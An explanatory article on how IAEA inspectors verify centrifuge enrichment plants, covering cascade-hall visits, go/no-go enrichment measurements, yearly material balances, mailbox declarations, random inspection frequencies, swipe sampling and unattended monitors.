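The IAEA's guide allows an owner to shroud sensitive items, such as by hanging curtains over them, only if restricting inspectors' access to the location could not adequately protect the secret. Keeping inspectors out of a room hides more than a curtain does, but it does not weaken the check if the room contains nothing they need. For example, their route to the cascade headers can bypass the workshop where rotors are assembled. But a curtain in the cascade hall might hide the kind of pipe they came to find. Shrouding is therefore a last resort for cases where a secret part and a pipe the inspectors must see are in the same place.

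### A measurement with only two results

Inspectors also have to check the enrichment of the gas in the pipes. *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades* reports that the six governments and two inspectorates settled in 1983 on a go/no-go measurement, which shows only whether the product gas is enriched to less than 20%, the threshold for highly enriched uranium (HEU).

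Uranium-235 emits gamma rays of a characteristic energy, many of which pass through the wall of a pipe, so a detector held against the outside can count them. The count depends on both the enrichment and the amount of gas, so the inspector must also measure the total uranium in the pipe, usually with a small radioactive source whose rays are absorbed by the uranium or make it emit X-rays. The ratio of the two measurements gives the enrichment. Uranium deposits inside the pipe complicate this because they also emit gamma rays and may come from gas that passed through months earlier.

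The measurement can be fairly rough because it has only two possible results. An instrument too imprecise to check the operator's accounts could still be good enough. Suppose the typical error is a quarter of the true value and the agency sets the alarm at 10% enrichment. Gas enriched to 5% would then trigger a false alarm only a few times in 100,000 measurements. Gas enriched to 20% would go undetected about 2% of the time, and gas enriched to 90% almost never.

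The owner also benefits from an instrument that displays only "pass" or "fail", because a detailed reading would reveal more about the plant. It would include the amount of gas in the pipe, which indicates the pressure at which the plant runs. Exact enrichments from several points along a cascade would show how much each stage separates, and so how good the machines are. The agency's criteria allow inspectors to take gas samples in the hall for laboratory analysis, but Durst and colleagues say that operators and governments seldom permit it. The reason is probably the same, since a laboratory would find the exact enrichment at the sampling point, along with any impurities. The agency instead takes samples elsewhere or wipes surfaces for traces of uranium.

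With so little detail, inspectors cannot distinguish between enrichment levels below 20%. Gas at 19% is still LEU, but by the formula for separative work, making it takes about 90% of the work needed to reach 90% enrichment. An alarm set at 10% would usually detect that gas, though a plant declared for 5% could still make uranium at 8% without triggering it. This would break the operator's declaration, and the agency would have to detect it by other means, such as measuring the product cylinders.

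The agency has used a portable monitor for these measurements, and later a fixed one at some plants. Both contain a radioactive source that the plant must store safely and that needs replacing every two or three years. The operator's safety staff must approve the instruments before use, so an inspector cannot arrive with a new detector and expect to take it into the hall.

### How many visits, and on which days

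Boyer and colleagues (2006) report that under the 1983 approach, inspectors would make 4 to 12 visits a year inside the cascade halls and 12 to 15 outside them at plants with a capacity of up to about 1,000 tonnes of SWU a year. The visits inside take little staff time. In a sample plan from the IAEA's 1985 booklet, twelve of them take one inspector-day each, out of 116 for the year. Most of the remaining time goes into checking the declared uranium.

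The agency based the frequency of visits on estimates of how long an operator would need to rearrange the cascades and how long the rearranged plant would then need to make a significant quantity of HEU. A 1,000-tonne plant that started with natural uranium and used its whole capacity could do the roughly 5,600 SWU of work in about two days. Visiting every one to three months therefore makes sense only if the rearrangement takes weeks, or if the operator can misuse only a small part of the plant without anyone noticing. The planners of the early 1980s were thinking of relatively small plants in which rearranging the cascades was slow and laborious.

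Inspectors have less time to detect misuse at larger plants. In *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, Goldston, Walker and Glaser consider a 4,000-tonne plant whose operator converts one 500-tonne unit to make weapons-usable uranium. If that unit ran on ten days' stock of 5% uranium and the continuing output of the other units, it could make 17 significant quantities a month, or one in less than two days.

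Inspectors can ask to enter the halls during a routine inspection that the agency has announced in advance, or they can arrive at the plant with no warning. The first option takes little extra effort because they are already at the plant, but only the hour of entry surprises the operator. An operator with a week's notice of the inspection could restore the cascades before the team arrived and leave them alone until it left. Visits during routine inspections therefore hinder an operator who needs to keep the plant rearranged for months, but they do much less against a short campaign between inspections.

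A wholly unannounced visit removes that safe period. It also costs more, since someone has to travel to the plant for what may be a morning's work. In 2006, Boyer and colleagues counted 6 to 10 visits a year outside the scheduled inspections, so the agency evidently thought the surprise was worth the expense. In 2009, Durst and colleagues gave a range of 4 to 14 hall visits a year.

Restricting inspections to working hours makes them more predictable. If inspectors may not enter between six on Friday evening and eight on Monday morning, the operator has 62 hours without risk of a visit, which is long enough to make nearly one and a half significant quantities at the rate Goldston and colleagues calculate. The operator would also have to rearrange and restore the cascades within the same weekend, or leave the altered pipes in place during the week, when an inspector might find them. This is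 a strong safeguard at a plant that would need extensive pipework, but a closed weekend is a real weakness at one that could change over by turning valves.

### What a clean visit proves

If the inspectors find nothing unusual, they know that on that day the pipes along the route matched the record, the seals were intact and the gas they measured was below 20% enrichment. They can also infer that the pipework probably hadn't undergone major changes in the preceding weeks, since these would have been hard to undo in two hours. They know much less about the gas that was in the pipes the day before.

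A normal result also does not rule out undeclared LEU production, because a cascade runs the same way whether or not its feed is declared. An inspector could detect the difference from the cylinders, but these are outside the hall.

Much of the remaining protection has to come from deterrence. Suppose the agency picks the days of its visits at random and an inspector who arrives during the misuse always notices it. If the plant stays rearranged for 30 days, twelve visits a year give a 64% chance of catching the misuse, and four visits give 29%. If the misuse lasts only a week, the chances fall to 21% and 7%. The agency aims for "high confidence" of detecting HEU production within a month, which is well above these figures, so the visits need to be combined with the other checks. But even a one-in-five chance of exposing a secret weapons programme may deter a government from misusing the plant.

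The deterrent is stronger because the IAEA follows up every sign that something may be wrong. Its 1985 booklet says it would be unrealistic to expect inspectors to witness an act of diversion, so they look for these signs, which it calls anomalies. Examples are a broken seal or a pipe that isn't in the drawings. Most anomalies have innocent causes, such as a mistake in the records, and the agency tries to explain each one before drawing a conclusion.

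The booklet also counts an inaccessible facility as an anomaly. A cheating operator who lets inspectors in on time may therefore expose the altered pipes, while one who keeps them waiting for a day creates an anomaly that the operator then has to explain. If the agency cannot verify that no diversion has taken place, its director general reports this to the Board of Governors, as in a case of suspected cheating. The inspectors need only a record that they asked for access and did not get it, not proof that the operator was hiding HEU. In an ordinary year none of this happens, and the agency includes the results of the visits in its annual report to the Board.

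These inspections burden an honest operator mainly by disrupting work and exposing information. Escorts must be available at two hours' notice, and staff may have to interrupt sensitive work. Inspectors who walk a hall from end to end also see enough to estimate the output of each machine, and the owner has to rely on the agency's duty of confidentiality to protect that figure.

The IAEA wrote in 1985 that if inspectors could not enter the cascade hall, it would have to surround the hall with seals and surveillance equipment to check everything that went in or out. It expected such a system to be complex, costly and intrusive.

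## How is the declared uranium checked, and how many inspections are enough?

At an enrichment plant, inspectors do most of their work outside the cascade halls, in the yards and handling rooms where staff weigh, store and connect the cylinders. There they check that the declared uranium is present and enriched to the declared level. These checks don't reveal how the centrifuges are built, because a full cylinder looks the same whatever machine filled it. Inspectors could calculate the plant's separative work from the yearly totals of feed, product and tails, but owners generally publish their plants' capacity anyway.

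These checks are therefore less contentious than visits to the halls. In December 2009 Urenco invited operators, inspectorates and governments to a conference on safeguards at centrifuge plants. According to Friend, in *URENCO Conference on GCEP Safeguards, held in December 2009*, all the working groups agreed that the operators' accounts and the yearly inventory are the basis of the whole system, but they agreed much less about when inspectors should come.

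### The yearly balance

Once a year the operator takes a physical inventory of all the uranium in the plant, and the inspectors verify it straight afterwards. The difference between what should be there and what staff find is the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

PB is the inventory at the beginning of the year, X is everything that came in, Y is everything that went out, and PE is the inventory at the end.

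The result is rarely zero, even when the operator is honest. Scales and samples have small errors, a little uranium stays behind in cylinders that count as empty, and some settles in the pipes, where it is hard to measure. Stopping the centrifuges for the count would be uneconomic, so the plant keeps running. Inspectors may watch staff replace the cylinders at the feed and withdrawal stations with ones the inspectors have already verified. They can then check the cylinders that were removed.

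The agency calculates one balance for total uranium and another for uranium-235. If an operator took a cylinder of 5% product and left the same weight of natural uranium in its place, total uranium would still balance, but six-sevenths of the cylinder's uranium-235 would be missing. According to the IAEA's 2019 guide, some plants also have a balance of separative work, which compares the declared flows with the plant's designed capacity. A plant that seems to be doing much less work than it could may be making undeclared product. But that comparison needs a reliable figure for capacity, and the output of each centrifuge is one of the things owners most want to hide.

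The yearly balance becomes less useful as plants grow. The agency expects a combined measurement error of about 0.2% at an enrichment plant, the smallest it expects at any plant that handles uranium in bulk. Boyer and colleagues calculated in 2010 the resulting standard error of the balance for plants that make 5% product from natural uranium. At 1,000 tonnes of SWU a year, it is 26 kg of uranium-235. The agency sets its alarm at three times the standard error, or 78 kg, to keep false alarms rare. One significant quantity of LEU contains 75 kg of uranium-235, and losing that much would set off the alarm a little under half the time. At 3,000 tonnes, the standard error is 79 kg, and the same loss would set off the alarm only about 2% of the time.

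*Defining the Needs for Non Destructive Assay* (Boyer, Swinhoe and colleagues, 2009) describes two ways an operator could exploit these errors. The operator could let the missing uranium appear in the MUF and pass it off as measurement error. Or it could leave the recorded weights and enrichments unchanged, so that the books balance, and hope that the inspectors' instruments are too imprecise to reveal that some cylinders hold less than they should. To guard against this, the agency measures a selection of cylinders itself and adds up the differences between its figures and the operator's.

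### Scales, gamma rays and samples

Inspectors usually weigh cylinders on the operator's scales, which are more accurate than anything they could bring. They test the scales with check weights that the agency can keep at the plant under seal. The weighing error is about 0.05%.

Weighing a cylinder does not measure its enrichment, so inspectors also hold a gamma detector against it. The reading is quick, but its random error is typically 4% of the true value for product, 10% for feed and 20% for tails. To reduce the error to between 0.1% and 0.5%, they send a sample of the uranium hexafluoride to an IAEA laboratory. The operator has to help take the sample, and the result may take months. Samples may also wait in a sealed cabinet at the plant until the end of the accounting year. Boyer and colleagues warn that if someone broke that seal, even by accident, the agency could lose confidence in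 the whole year's samples.

The agency needs both methods because an operator can falsify a cylinder to different degrees. Replacing a full cylinder with an empty one is a gross defect, and removing a substantial part of the contents is a partial defect. Scales and gamma detectors are accurate enough to detect both. A bias defect is a small shortfall repeated over many cylinders. If an operator filled product cylinders with uranium enriched to 4.8% and declared it as 5%, the weight would be right and the gamma reading would be within its normal error. Each cylinder in the 2010 model holds about 1,390 kg of uranium, so each would contain 2.8 kg less uranium-235 than declared, and the shortfall over 27 cylinders would add up to a significant quantity. A laboratory sample from any one of the 27 would reveal the difference.

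### How many cylinders to check

About 230 feed cylinders enter the 1,000-tonne model plant each year, and it fills 106 product cylinders and 212 tails cylinders. Inspectors cannot measure them all, so they choose at random. If N is the number of cylinders of one kind, m is the number an operator would have to falsify to obtain a significant quantity, and β is the chance of missing them all that the agency will accept, then the number to check is

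n = N(1 − β^(1/m)).

An operator would have to empty two product cylinders to get 75 kg of uranium-235. For an even chance of picking at least one of the two, inspectors have to check 32 of the 106 product cylinders. The same calculation gives 68 feed cylinders and 44 tails cylinders, for a total of 144 a year. Boyer and colleagues estimate that gamma measurements would be enough for 104 of these and that the other 40 would need laboratory samples. At a 9,000-tonne plant, the number of samples rises to 356.

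The IAEA's stated aim is to have the whole flow available for verification and to verify at least 20% of it, chosen at random. If two product cylinders were empty, checking 20% of the cylinders would give a 36% chance of finding at least one of them. An even chance requires checking about 30%, which the agency can do by adding inspections.

Making the whole flow available for inspection matters as much as the percentage inspected. If an operator knew some cylinders would leave before any inspector could see them, it could choose those to falsify. Under the traditional arrangement, inspectors come once a month, and the operator keeps each cylinder for about 30 days before shipping it or feeding it into the plant. Every cylinder is therefore on site for at least one visit and may be picked for inspection.

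The weakness of a monthly schedule is that the operator knows when inspectors will come. An operator making extra LEU from undeclared feed, a possibility the 1983 approach had not addressed, could disconnect the undeclared cylinders before each visit and reconnect them afterwards. Knowing the schedule hardly matters for cylinders that have to be on site anyway.

### The mailbox

Random visits solve that problem but create another. An inspector who arrives on an arbitrary day needs to know what should be in the plant at that moment, and an operator who prepared the list after learning of the visit could make it match whatever the inspectors were about to find. A mailbox declaration prevents this by committing the operator to a record before anyone at the plant knows which day the agency will check.

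Boyer and colleagues set out the procedure in their 2006 study for the US government's Brookhaven National Laboratory. Every day the operator enters the final weight and enrichment of each feed, product and tails cylinder into a tamper-resistant computer. For cylinders connected to the process, the operator also enters, as close to real time as possible, the cylinder's number, the station it is attached to, its weight, its nominal enrichment, and when staff connected and disconnected it. The operator cannot retrieve or alter an entry afterwards.

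After recording a cylinder's weight, the operator must keep the cylinder in an agreed place for a fixed number of days or weeks so that inspectors have time to check it. Without this rule, inspectors could not check most of the record. An operator could also choose to falsify the weights of only those cylinders about to leave for a fuel factory, and inspectors who arrived a day later would be unable to weigh them.

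The agency then picks a day at random and announces the visit at short notice. The IAEA's guide gives 24 hours as an example, while operators normally get a week. On arrival, the inspectors open the mailbox and compare its contents with what they find. They count the cylinders attached at the feed and withdrawal stations, read their numbers, and weigh, measure and sample a selection of the stored ones.

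A day's warning would give staff time to disconnect and hide an undeclared cylinder, so the Brookhaven proposal adds video cameras at the stations. The agency could switch them on when it announces the visit, to record any cylinder that staff remove before the inspectors arrive. If the cameras ran all the time, the agency could also compare the number of connected cylinders with the number declared in the mailbox for every day, and look for odd maintenance work around the pipes. Cameras are easier to accept at the stations than in a cascade hall because they show cylinders and not centrifuges.

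An operator with undeclared feed either lists the cylinder in the mailbox, which declares it and adds its contents to the material balance, or leaves it out and risks an inspector finding it connected. Finding an unlisted cylinder connected is enough to establish a violation, without a measurement or laboratory analysis.

David Gordon and Jonathan Sanborn of Brookhaven had already proposed the idea in 1984, for the planned centrifuge plant at Portsmouth. Over the next two decades, inspectors used mailboxes at some other plants that handle uranium in bulk, such as fuel factories. In the 1990s the agency tried one at Portsmouth's older gaseous diffusion plant, where it was verifying the dilution of HEU to LEU. *The "Mailbox" Computer System for the IAEA Verification Experiment on HEU Downblending* (Aronson, 2000) describes the computer.

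### Fewer visits or shorter waits

An operator wants to ship cylinders quickly, and an inspectorate wants to make as few trips as possible. The Brookhaven study calculated the trade-off between shipping speed and the number of inspections at a 1,000-tonne plant, while keeping a 50% chance of detecting the loss of a significant quantity of declared uranium.

| Random inspections a year | Days the operator holds each cylinder | Days each inspection lasts |
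|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32 | 5 |
| 10 | 20 | 3 |
| 14 | 14 | 3 |
| 18 | 11 | 2 |

The number of inspections multiplied by the holding time is between 192 and 200 in every row. Dividing by 365 gives the average number of inspections that would take place while a cylinder is on site, which is about half. Halving the holding time therefore requires roughly twice as many inspections.

This also means that many cylinders would come and go between inspections, so inspectors would have to check a larger share of those on site. In most of the Brookhaven calculations, a falsified cylinder that was on site had a 60–80% chance of selection, compared with about 30% for a product cylinder in the later model, where all are available. Inspectors would take about as many laboratory samples as under monthly inspections, but more gamma measurements, which are cheap. A separate formula, from Nishimura at the Japanese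 company Nuclear Fuel Industries, gave similar results when applied to the study's figures.

Boyer and colleagues recommended 10 to 14 inspections because they thought that operators would probably not tolerate a 32-day wait and that the agency would not want to make 18 trips. Fourteen inspections would cut the existing wait of about 30 days by more than half. Operators evidently found that wait a nuisance, because they had sometimes asked the agency to come outside its normal schedule so that they could send uranium to fuel makers on time. In the 2010 model, a 14-day wait would leave about four filled product cylinders idle at any moment, and a 32-day wait about nine.

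### Why thirteen inspections

Detecting undeclared cylinders is a different problem from checking declared ones, since the holding time does not apply to them. What matters is how long they are connected. Suppose that an operator could cheat on any of T0 days in a year and has undeclared cylinders attached on T of them. An inspection on a randomly chosen day finds them with probability T/T0 and misses them with probability 1 − T/T0. If the agency chooses each day independently, r inspections all miss with probability (1 − T/T0)^r. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

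P = 1 − (1 − T/T0)^r.

The Brookhaven example is a 1,000-tonne plant whose operator secretly uses 20% of its capacity to make extra LEU at 5%. That yields 4.08 kg of uranium-235 a day, so a significant quantity of 75 kg takes 18.4 days, which the study rounds up to 19. On the model plant's figures, the operator would need only between two and three cylinders of undeclared feed, and would fill just over one with product and just over two with tails.

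Boyer and colleagues assume that nobody would try this during the yearly inventory, when inspectors are expected for 14 days, which leaves 351 days. A single random inspection then has a 5.4% chance of falling on one of the 19 days. The probability that twelve inspections all miss those days is (332/351)^12, or 51.3%, so the chance of detection is 48.7%, just below the agency's goal of 50%. A thirteenth inspection raises the chance of detection to 51.5%.

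An operator who used less of the plant's capacity over a longer time would be easier to catch. At 10% of capacity instead of 20%, the undeclared cylinders would have to stay connected for about twice as long, so each random visit would be twice as likely to coincide with them. The formula gives the following numbers for other shares of the same plant's capacity.

| Share of capacity used secretly | Days to make 75 kg of uranium-235 | Random inspections for a 50% chance |
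|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74 | 3 |
| 10% | 37 | 7 |
| 20% | 19 | 13 |
| 40% | 10 | 24 |

Speed therefore protects an operator against random visits, but it has a drawback. An operator who hides 40% of a plant's output declares little more than half of what the machines can do, and a balance of separative work could reveal that sort of gap.

The same percentage of capacity enriches much more uranium at a bigger plant. An operator who used 20% of a 3,000-tonne plant would need only seven days, and the agency would have to make 35 random visits for an even chance of finding the cylinders. For Georges Besse II, at 7,500 tonnes, the figures are three days and 81 visits. In *Defining the Needs for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Advanced Safeguards*, Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues (2010) say large plants need 30 to 40 inspections a year or more. At that frequency, they add, the agency might almost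 as well station an inspector there permanently, given the labour, the travel and the disturbance to the operator.

Raising the chance of detection from about even to 90% would take 42 inspections in the original example. *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues* (Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2010) uses a goal of 50% for a state that has only a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and 20% for one that has also accepted the additional protocol, which gives the agency wider access and information. Four inspections would be just about enough for 20%. An operator who wanted a significant quantity every year would also risk detection each year. If that risk is 51.5% a year, the chance of going undetected for three years is only 11%.

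### What the formula takes for granted

The formula's most important assumption is that an inspector who is in the plant on the right day will detect the undeclared cylinder. In practice, the inspector has to notice one cylinder among many that look the same, read its number correctly and see that it is missing from the mailbox. If inspectors spotted only half of the violations present during their visits, 13 visits would give a 30% chance of detection, and reaching 50% would take 26.

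Inspectors may have difficulty identifying cylinders, because an operator might give an undeclared cylinder the same number as a declared one. At the 2009 conference, the working groups agreed that the industry needed a single worldwide system of permanent, unique, machine-readable cylinder numbers, and the World Nuclear Transport Institute published a standard for one in 2017. The operator might also feed gas in through a temporary connection away from the declared stations, which even a perfect count of the cylinders there would not reveal. Inspectors would have to find such a connection by checking the plant's design and visiting the halls.

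Inspection dates also have to be unpredictable. If the agency announced that it would make exactly thirteen visits and had made the last by October, an operator could cheat in November without risking an inspection. A rule that two visits never fall in the same fortnight would create a similar safe period after every inspection. Choosing dates independently at random avoids both problems, but it sometimes puts two inspections in the same week, which looks like poor planning to the staff who escort the inspectors.

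Closed weekends are worse, and they also weaken the visits to the cascade halls. The 18.4 days of production in the example amount to about 440 hours, which an operator could fit into eight weekends of 62 hours by connecting the cylinders each Friday and removing them before Monday. The formula would still give 51.5%, but inspectors would have no chance of finding the cylinders. Cameras would close this gap if they ran continuously, but not if they started only when the agency announced a visit.

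Finally, the calculation counts visits but not the other work inspectors could do during them. The Brookhaven study proposed 14 random inspections a year plus the yearly inventory. These would satisfy the requirement for undeclared cylinders, replace the 11 monthly inspections, and let inspectors make their unannounced visits to the cascade halls on the same trips. At the time, the agency was travelling to centrifuge plants as many as 17 to 21 times a year without any means of detecting undeclared LEU. On paper, the new arrangement would detect more with similar effort.

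### The trial at Gronau

The IAEA had already drawn up a new model approach for centrifuge plants that included mailboxes and random inspections, and a trial at Urenco's plant in Gronau, Germany, tested whether it was practical. Peter Friend of Urenco and three co-authors, one of whom worked for Euratom, reported on the trial in July 2008. According to the 2009 and 2010 Los Alamos papers on the needs of enrichment safeguards, the trial successfully demonstrated the concept.

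That is useful evidence that a working commercial plant can keep such a record and receive inspectors on random days. Nobody at Gronau was trying to cheat, so the experience there did not test the chance of detection, and 51.5% is still a calculated figure.

At the Urenco conference more than a year after the success at Gronau, Friend noted that inspectors were still verifying the flow of uranium on regularly scheduled visits, and that delegates disagreed about switching to random ones. Supporters expected the deterrent effect of random visits to allow fewer inspections and so lower costs. Opponents doubted that seeing part of the flow by surprise was worth as much as having all of it available on known dates. Some expected random visits to be messy and to waste a lot of time on site.

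Both sides were partly right, because scheduled visits are suited to checking declared cylinders and surprise visits to finding undeclared ones. Under the Brookhaven plan, inspectors would check less of the declared flow in return for some chance of finding undeclared cylinders.

Later adoption of the mailbox seems to have been partial. In *Overview of Conducted Field Trials at URENCO*, Veldhof (2014) lists it among the methods the company had tried, and reports that some of these had led to practical use while others were still under development, but does not say which. By 2019 the IAEA's guide told designers to expect interim inspections that were usually monthly, random unannounced ones several times a year, or both. It described the mailbox as an option that could achieve the same verification with fewer inspection days, not as the rule at every plant.

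## What did the 1983 approach miss, and what was added?

The IAEA added random inspections and mailboxes to its model approach more than twenty years after the Hexapartite Safeguards Project (HSP), largely because inspectors had no good way to detect undeclared feed under the HSP. The 1983 approach also suited much smaller plants than companies later built. Since the 1990s the agency has worked on both weaknesses with laboratory analysis, cameras and unattended monitoring, in which sealed instruments keep measuring when no inspector is present.

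### Undeclared feed

The negotiators considered undeclared feed, according to *Radiation-Triggered Surveillance for UF6 Monitoring* (Curtis, 2015). They concluded that checks on declared cylinders and visits to the cascade halls would deter it well enough at plants with a capacity below 2,000 tonnes of SWU a year, and they left no clear provisions for detecting it. They also debated at length whether inspectors should monitor the edge of the cascade area as a closed boundary, but decided that limited-frequency unannounced access (LFUA) made this unnecessary.

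A monitored boundary would have been more useful against undeclared feed than the 1983 measures, because the extra uranium has to cross the boundary on the way in and again on the way out.

The omission matters because a secret plant fed with uranium enriched to 5% would need only about a quarter of the separative work of one fed with natural uranium, as Boyer and colleagues pointed out in 2010. Such a plant could be smaller and easier to hide. A state could also use undeclared LEU to fuel a reactor that produces plutonium.

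### Plants that outgrew the approach

Accounts differ on how large a plant the negotiators had in mind. The planned numbers of inspections were for plants of up to about 1,000 tonnes, while Curtis gives 2,000 tonnes as the limit for their judgment about undeclared feed. Today's large plants far exceed both figures. Urenco's plant in New Mexico produces about 5,000 tonnes a year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Urenco USA feeds UF6 into new U.S. commercial enrichment cascade*, and Georges Besse II is larger. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *URENCO enrichment capacity expansion plans* (2026) puts the company's planned additions at 2,500 tonnes, which is more than the capacity of any plant the 1983 judgment covered.

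The yearly material balance is of little use at this scale. For a 9,000-tonne plant, Boyer and colleagues calculated a standard error of 220 kg of uranium-235, so an operator would have to remove nearly nine significant quantities of LEU before the alarm had an even chance of going off.

Plant size also undermines the goal of detecting HEU production within a month. Goldston and colleagues estimated that a misused 4,000-tonne plant could produce 17 significant quantities a month. Inspectors who discovered the misuse on the thirtieth day would meet the goal, but the state would already have enough HEU for about 17 bombs by the agency's reckoning, and some of it might already be metal.

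Goldston and colleagues offer the estimate only as a rough guide, and it leaves out the time needed to prepare the plant. But even a rate several times lower would make a one-month goal too slow, because that goal gives useful warning only if a month's misuse yields about one bomb's worth of material. At a large plant, the agency needs to hear of a problem within days and be ready to send someone at once, so a few visits a year are not enough.

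### Particles that outlast the gas

Inspectors have taken swipe samples in cascade halls since 1996 to look for uranium enriched above the declared level. Small amounts of uranium hexafluoride gas leak from the pipes and react with moisture in the air, forming particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across or smaller, which settle on nearby surfaces. A large plant releases only about 100 grams of the gas a year, according to *Incorporation of New, Automated Environmental Sampling Systems into Safeguards Approaches* (Boyer, Anheier and colleagues, 2013). That is enough because a laboratory can measure the enrichment of a single particle.

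Two inspectors take each sample. One handles only the clean cloths and bags, and the other wipes the surfaces. They take at least four swipes per sample and can take extra ones for the state. Before starting, they swipe their own clothes, because an inspector who checked HEU at a research reactor the day before could carry particles into the plant. Each sample takes 15 to 30 minutes to collect, and each swipe costs about $1,000, including the laboratory work. The IAEA's guidance suggests one to three samples a month at large plants.

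Swipes can show what was in the pipes before an inspector's visit, because particles remain after the gas has gone. At Urenco's Capenhurst plant in England, the IAEA and Urenco tested the method in a new hall from before it opened in 1997 until it reached full production. The samples showed each step, from natural uranium to the first product, enriched to 3.4%, and then to the maximum enrichment of 5.1%.

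The owner discloses little, because a swipe reveals which enrichments the plant has handled but not the speed of a rotor or the output of a machine. The agency controls the samples and sends them to its own laboratory or to approved laboratories in member states. The state can repeat the analysis on its extra swipes if it disputes the result.

Interpreting the results is harder. At one centrifuge plant, laboratories found enriched particles that did not match the declarations, and investigators traced them to a disused gaseous diffusion plant next door. Even when a particle comes from the right building, its cause can be unclear. Paudel, Springfels and Wood (2022) point out in *Assessing High Fidelity Multi-Component Models to Facilitate Safeguards* that unexpectedly high enrichment may come from deliberate misuse, but also from a failed machine or from a cascade that overshot while starting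 up. The swipe does not show which of these happened, so the IAEA treats a single particle as a reason to investigate and does not base a conclusion on it.

The results are also slow. The laboratories can process a swipe in two weeks, but shipping and a queue of other samples often make the agency wait more than a month. Swipes therefore cannot routinely meet the one-month goal for HEU, and at a large plant they might confirm the misuse long after the state had the HEU it wanted. They are probably most valuable as a deterrent, because an operator cannot be sure it has left no trace. Delegates at Urenco's 2009 conference agreed to describe swipes as "invaluable, but not foolproof", according to Friend.

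Swipes help detect undeclared feed only in special cases, because the particles would usually have the plant's normal enrichment. They might help if the feed came from another source and had unusual proportions of the rarer isotopes. Uranium recovered from used reactor fuel, for example, contains uranium-236.

### Cameras where the cylinders connect

The IAEA's new model approach of 2006 addressed undeclared feed directly. Besides random inspections and mailboxes, it recommended that the agency seal every cylinder, install cameras where cylinders are connected to the process, or both. Sealing turned out to be awkward because staff attach and detach cylinders so often that an inspector would have to be on site all the time to avoid delaying the work.

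A camera can record how many cylinders arrive and leave between inspections, and sometimes their identification numbers. It cannot measure how much uranium flows out of a cylinder, and Curtis notes that the pictures may not even prove that staff connected the cylinder. The operator therefore still has to file mailbox declarations.

Cameras at the stations are also easier to justify legally than cameras in the cascade hall. A state can refuse cameras in the hall on the ground that it contains a commercially sensitive process step, but Curtis says this protection does not extend to the feed and withdrawal areas. The agency controls the recordings and keeps them in housings that reveal tampering. State representatives may sit with the inspectors who review the images.

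Reviewing the footage is the main difficulty. The agency's cameras nearly always start recording when something moves, which works well in a storage vault that people seldom enter. In a busy handling area, they produce thousands of files a month, most of them showing staff and equipment doing routine work. Curtis proposed triggering the cameras with radiation detectors, so that they would record passing cylinders but not passing technicians. In 2015 he knew of no enrichment plant with such a system.

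### Measuring enrichment without an inspector

The monitors developed from the HSP's yes-or-no measurement had mixed results. For many years, Capenhurst had a fixed monitor on the product pipes of 22 cascades. According to Friend, many delegates in 2009 thought it was too expensive and its old software was hard to use. It also gave a few false alarms, and Urenco came to trust swipes more. Capenhurst had already withdrawn its portable monitor in 2008 because it had become unreliable. By 2019, the IAEA reported, the plant had also removed the fixed monitor and was waiting for a replacement.

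The newer on-line enrichment monitor fits on a pipe that collects gas from a group of cascades. A gamma detector measures how much uranium-235 is in the pipe, while temperature and pressure readings give the total gas density. Together, these measurements give the enrichment. Lebrun, Moeslinger and colleagues (2016) write in *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)* that American laboratories and the IAEA developed it over several years.

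Earlier monitors protected secrets by reporting only a pass or a fail, not the exact enrichment. The new monitor calculates the exact enrichment, but the gas it measures comes from perhaps ten cascades at once, so the figure reveals little about how well any one of them performs. The sensors sit inside the agency's own sealed enclosure, which makes the measurement independent of the operator.

A 4,000-tonne plant like the one Goldston and colleagues describe would need 24 of these monitors, one on each feed, product and tails pipe of its eight units. If each gave one false alarm a year, the agency would receive two a month. It would have to send inspectors each time or start ignoring the alarms. The operator would also soon tire of the visits. Goldston and colleagues therefore say such instruments need extraordinarily low false alarm rates.

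Another new instrument, the unattended cylinder verification station, measures cylinders outside the process. The operator places a cylinder on a cradle, which weighs and identifies it while detectors count its gamma rays and neutrons. The gamma rays that inspectors measure with a hand-held detector come mostly from uranium near the cylinder wall, because the uranium absorbs those from farther in. Neutrons penetrate much better. They are produced when particles from decaying uranium-234 strike fluorine atoms. Uranium-234 becomes enriched along with uranium-235, so the neutron count helps determine the enrichment. With both kinds of detector, the station can assess the contents of the whole cylinder, according to *Longstanding Nuclear Safeguards Project Wraps up with a System Sendoff* (Brim, 2021).

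The station doesn't reveal centrifuge secrets, since it measures only what the plant receives and ships. It could also save the operator time, because product could leave the plant without waiting for an inspector if the agency trusted the station's measurements and could track the cylinders afterwards.

### Trusting the operator's own scales

Enrichment monitors and cylinder stations are not well suited to finding undeclared feed, because the gas in the pipes would have its usual enrichment and nobody would bring an undeclared cylinder to the station. The most direct sign is a change in cylinder weight, since feed cylinders get lighter as they empty and product and tails cylinders get heavier as they fill. Operators already track these changes with load cells, which are electronic scales built into the feed and withdrawal stations. In *Load cell monitoring in Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*,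 Carchon, Dechamp and colleagues (2010) argue that continuous access to the weights would help inspectors detect every kind of diversion they considered.

The load cells belong to the operator. Goldston and colleagues point out that the agency does not fully control them, so they are not an independent source of data. The researchers would prefer a flow meter on the main pipes, under the agency's seal and next to the enrichment monitor. Most delegates at the Urenco conference had no interest in flow meters, which they considered unnecessary, too intrusive, or a harder way to learn what the load cells could show.

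Some delegates also argued for limiting how thoroughly inspectors check a declared plant, because a state that found the checks too tight would build a secret one instead. This is a reasonable objection to ever finer checks for HEU, but a weaker one to checks for undeclared feed, because a secret plant could be small if it started with LEU made from that feed.

One reason to use the operator's equipment is its accuracy. The specification that Boyer and colleagues cite for an independent, unattended weighing system allowed random errors of 10–20%, compared with about 0.05% for an accountancy scale. Sharing equipment also saves money and space, but the agency then needs authentication, meaning evidence that the data are genuine and that nobody has altered them.

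Inspectors can get part of that evidence by being present when the operator installs and calibrates the instrument, and by testing it later with the agency's sealed check weights. To protect the data, the inspectorate can take custody of a copy as soon as the instrument produces it, so that the operator cannot revise it later to match what inspectors find. A mailbox works on the same principle, except that here a machine makes the entries.

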